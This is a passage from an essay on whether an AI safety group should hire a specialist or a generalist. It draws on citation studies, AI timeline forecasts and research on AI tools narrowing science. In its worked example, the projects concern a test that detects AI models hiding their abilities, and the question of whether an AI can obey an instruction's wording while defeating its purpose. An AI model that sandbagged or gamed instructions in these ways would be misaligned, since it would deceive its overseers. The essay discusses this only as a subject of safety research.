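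I would give the mixed team more weight for a large organisation than for a small one.

### From published papers to job candidates

Studies of journal articles miss much of the work in AI safety, which researchers often publish at conferences, in online posts or not at all. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Work that a company keeps secret can't collect citations, however useful it is. The same applies to much of the engineering that builds safety measures into products. MATS's interviewees said people outside the leading AI companies cannot study this work.

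Citations may also be a poor measure of how useful published work is. A test that three companies use to decide whether to release a model could matter more than a paper with 500 citations. Sparse autoencoders became very popular before researchers had shown that the method beat simpler ones.

Most of the studies describe papers rather than people. Uzzi and colleagues' results could help Ana decide what to read, but they don't show whether Ben would write better papers than she would. Nee and colleagues, Teodoridis and colleagues, and Nagle and Teodoridis did compare people, although the generalist mathematicians were much less broad than Ben.

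The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that experience with a topic helps. Alnor found this, as did Nee and colleagues, and the likely reasons for it don't depend on how a field publishes. The exact hit rates for unusual journal pairs are much less likely to apply, because AI safety researchers make little use of journals.

### How much time a recruit has

An employer who expects to keep someone for ten years can wait while they learn a new field, but AI may shorten that period. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

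Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish forecaster gave such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Forecasts that change this quickly could change again, so the group should choose someone who would be useful on either timetable.

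Suppose a specialist does one unit of useful work a year. A recruit from another field does 40% less than the specialist in her first year, in line with the lower hit rate that Hill and colleagues estimated for people entering a new broad field. In each later year she does 20% more than the specialist because of what she brought from her old field. She has done 0.6 units to the specialist's 1 after one year, catches up after three, and is ahead by 5.4 to 5 after five. The 20% is invented, but the example shows how a short horizon favours people who need little retraining.

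Highly novel papers took about four years to overtake others in citations, but this delay matters less in AI safety hiring than it might seem, because colleagues can use a result as soon as they hear about it.

### Whether AI tools make breadth or depth scarcer

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on the range of research. It covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, about 311,000 of which a language model identified as applying AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

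Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measuring how wide an area samples of papers covered. Samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower area than samples of papers that didn't. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, a sign that researchers were gathering around popular results without building on each other's work. AI use was most concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which may explain the narrowing.

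The study left out computer science and mathematics, and most of its AI papers used older methods that analyse data, rather than chatbots that can explain another field. Early results from after ChatGPT's release looked similar. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully show that AI caused the differences.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* found that research using AI made more novel combinations and had more impact in both the short and long term. This seems to contradict the evidence of narrowing, but both can be true, because each paper may combine unusual sources even if many of the papers address the same few topics. The narrowing gives employers a reason to value someone who chooses questions that others are neglecting, and a specialist may be as good at this as a generalist.

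Neither study tested what happens when a language model can supply knowledge from almost any field. Generalists are valuable partly because they know that certain methods exist. If Ana asks a model how other professions detect people who fake poor performance, it can direct her to the psychiatric literature in seconds, so she has less need for a colleague who has read it.

A researcher who uses AI tools to borrow from psychiatry still has to judge whether a psychiatric interview would work on an AI model. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers use AI tools much more effectively than junior ones, because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. If the same is true of research, easier access to other fields makes the ability to check an answer scarcer, as we would expect from Weitzman's theory of recombination.

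This favours depth over a slight acquaintance with many fields, but it doesn't count against someone with serious training in two, who can check a model's claims about both and notice when it connects them wrongly. Ben's breadth is worth more if he knows tax law well than if he has written one paper on it. Models are also gaining depth, and will soon match the best specialists if Lifland and colleagues are right. The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and research taste and strategic judgement to become more valuable. No study has yet compared how much broad and narrow researchers gain from the same tools.

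### Choosing between Ana and Ben

Suppose the safety group has a working test that detects when AI models hide their abilities, and wants someone to run it on new models and improve it over the next year. Ana has ten years' experience with neural networks. Ben has published two papers on neural networks, but did most of his work in tax law, on why people keep finding ways around new rules.

The group is also considering a different project, on the open theoretical question of whether developers can write instructions so that a capable AI system cannot follow their wording and still defeat their purpose. Nobody has an agreed method for answering this, and tax lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem among people.

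| Earlier evidence | Improving the test | The theoretical question |
|---|---|---|
| Nee and colleagues, and Alnor, on experience of a topic | Clearly favours Ana | Favours Ben if his tax research proves relevant |
| Hill and colleagues on changing direction | Favours Ana | Favours whoever can reuse more of their earlier work |
| Teodoridis and colleagues on mathematicians | Favours Ana if new results come from machine learning | Slightly favours Ben if few new results are arriving |
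| Nagle and Teodoridis on the Kinect | Matters only if the test needs an outside tool | Slightly favours Ben |
| Shi and Evans on outsiders | Little help | Favours Ben if he brings a developed method |
| Uzzi and colleagues on journal pairs | A reason for Ana to keep borrowing from psychiatry | A reason to build on one established theory |
| Leibel and Bornmann on team size | No help | No help |

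For the test, the group should initially prefer Ana, because the studies comparing people and those comparing papers agree, the project has a short timetable, and she needs the least supervision. Ben could change that only by showing unusual skill as an engineer. Such skill might be enough, since software engineering scores predicted the choices of MATS mentors in control and oversight somewhat better than relevant research skills did, though the difference could be due to chance.

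Ana and Ben are much closer on the theoretical question. Ben has a slight advantage, but only because one of his three fields bears on the problem. If he had studied only insects and neural networks, the advantage would probably disappear. Ana would be better at recognising a theory that could never apply to a real neural network. If the answer needs a mathematical theory of incentives, an economist like Bergemann or Morris would be a better choice than either. One theoretical project at MATS likewise calls for a specialist from another field, with a background in statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics, rather than a generalist.

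A paid work trial would give the group evidence about Ana and Ben that studies of other researchers can't. Some of MATS's interviewees suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates, though the candidates would produce less research. For the first project, the group could give Ana and Ben the same version of the test with an error planted in it and let them use any AI tools they like. The group would then see who finds the error, whose code other people can use, and how much help each needs.

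For the theoretical question, it could ask each candidate to write a plan in the first week that states what result would make them abandon it. By the fourth week, it should be clear whether Ben can turn what he knows about tax avoidance into a precise claim about AI systems or has only an appealing comparison. The judges should read the plans without names, and they should include someone from outside machine learning, because Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise.

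Four weeks suits the first project better than the second. MATS's interviewees thought even three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A six-month contract would be a fairer test of someone working on the open question, although six months is a large part of the time available if AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027.
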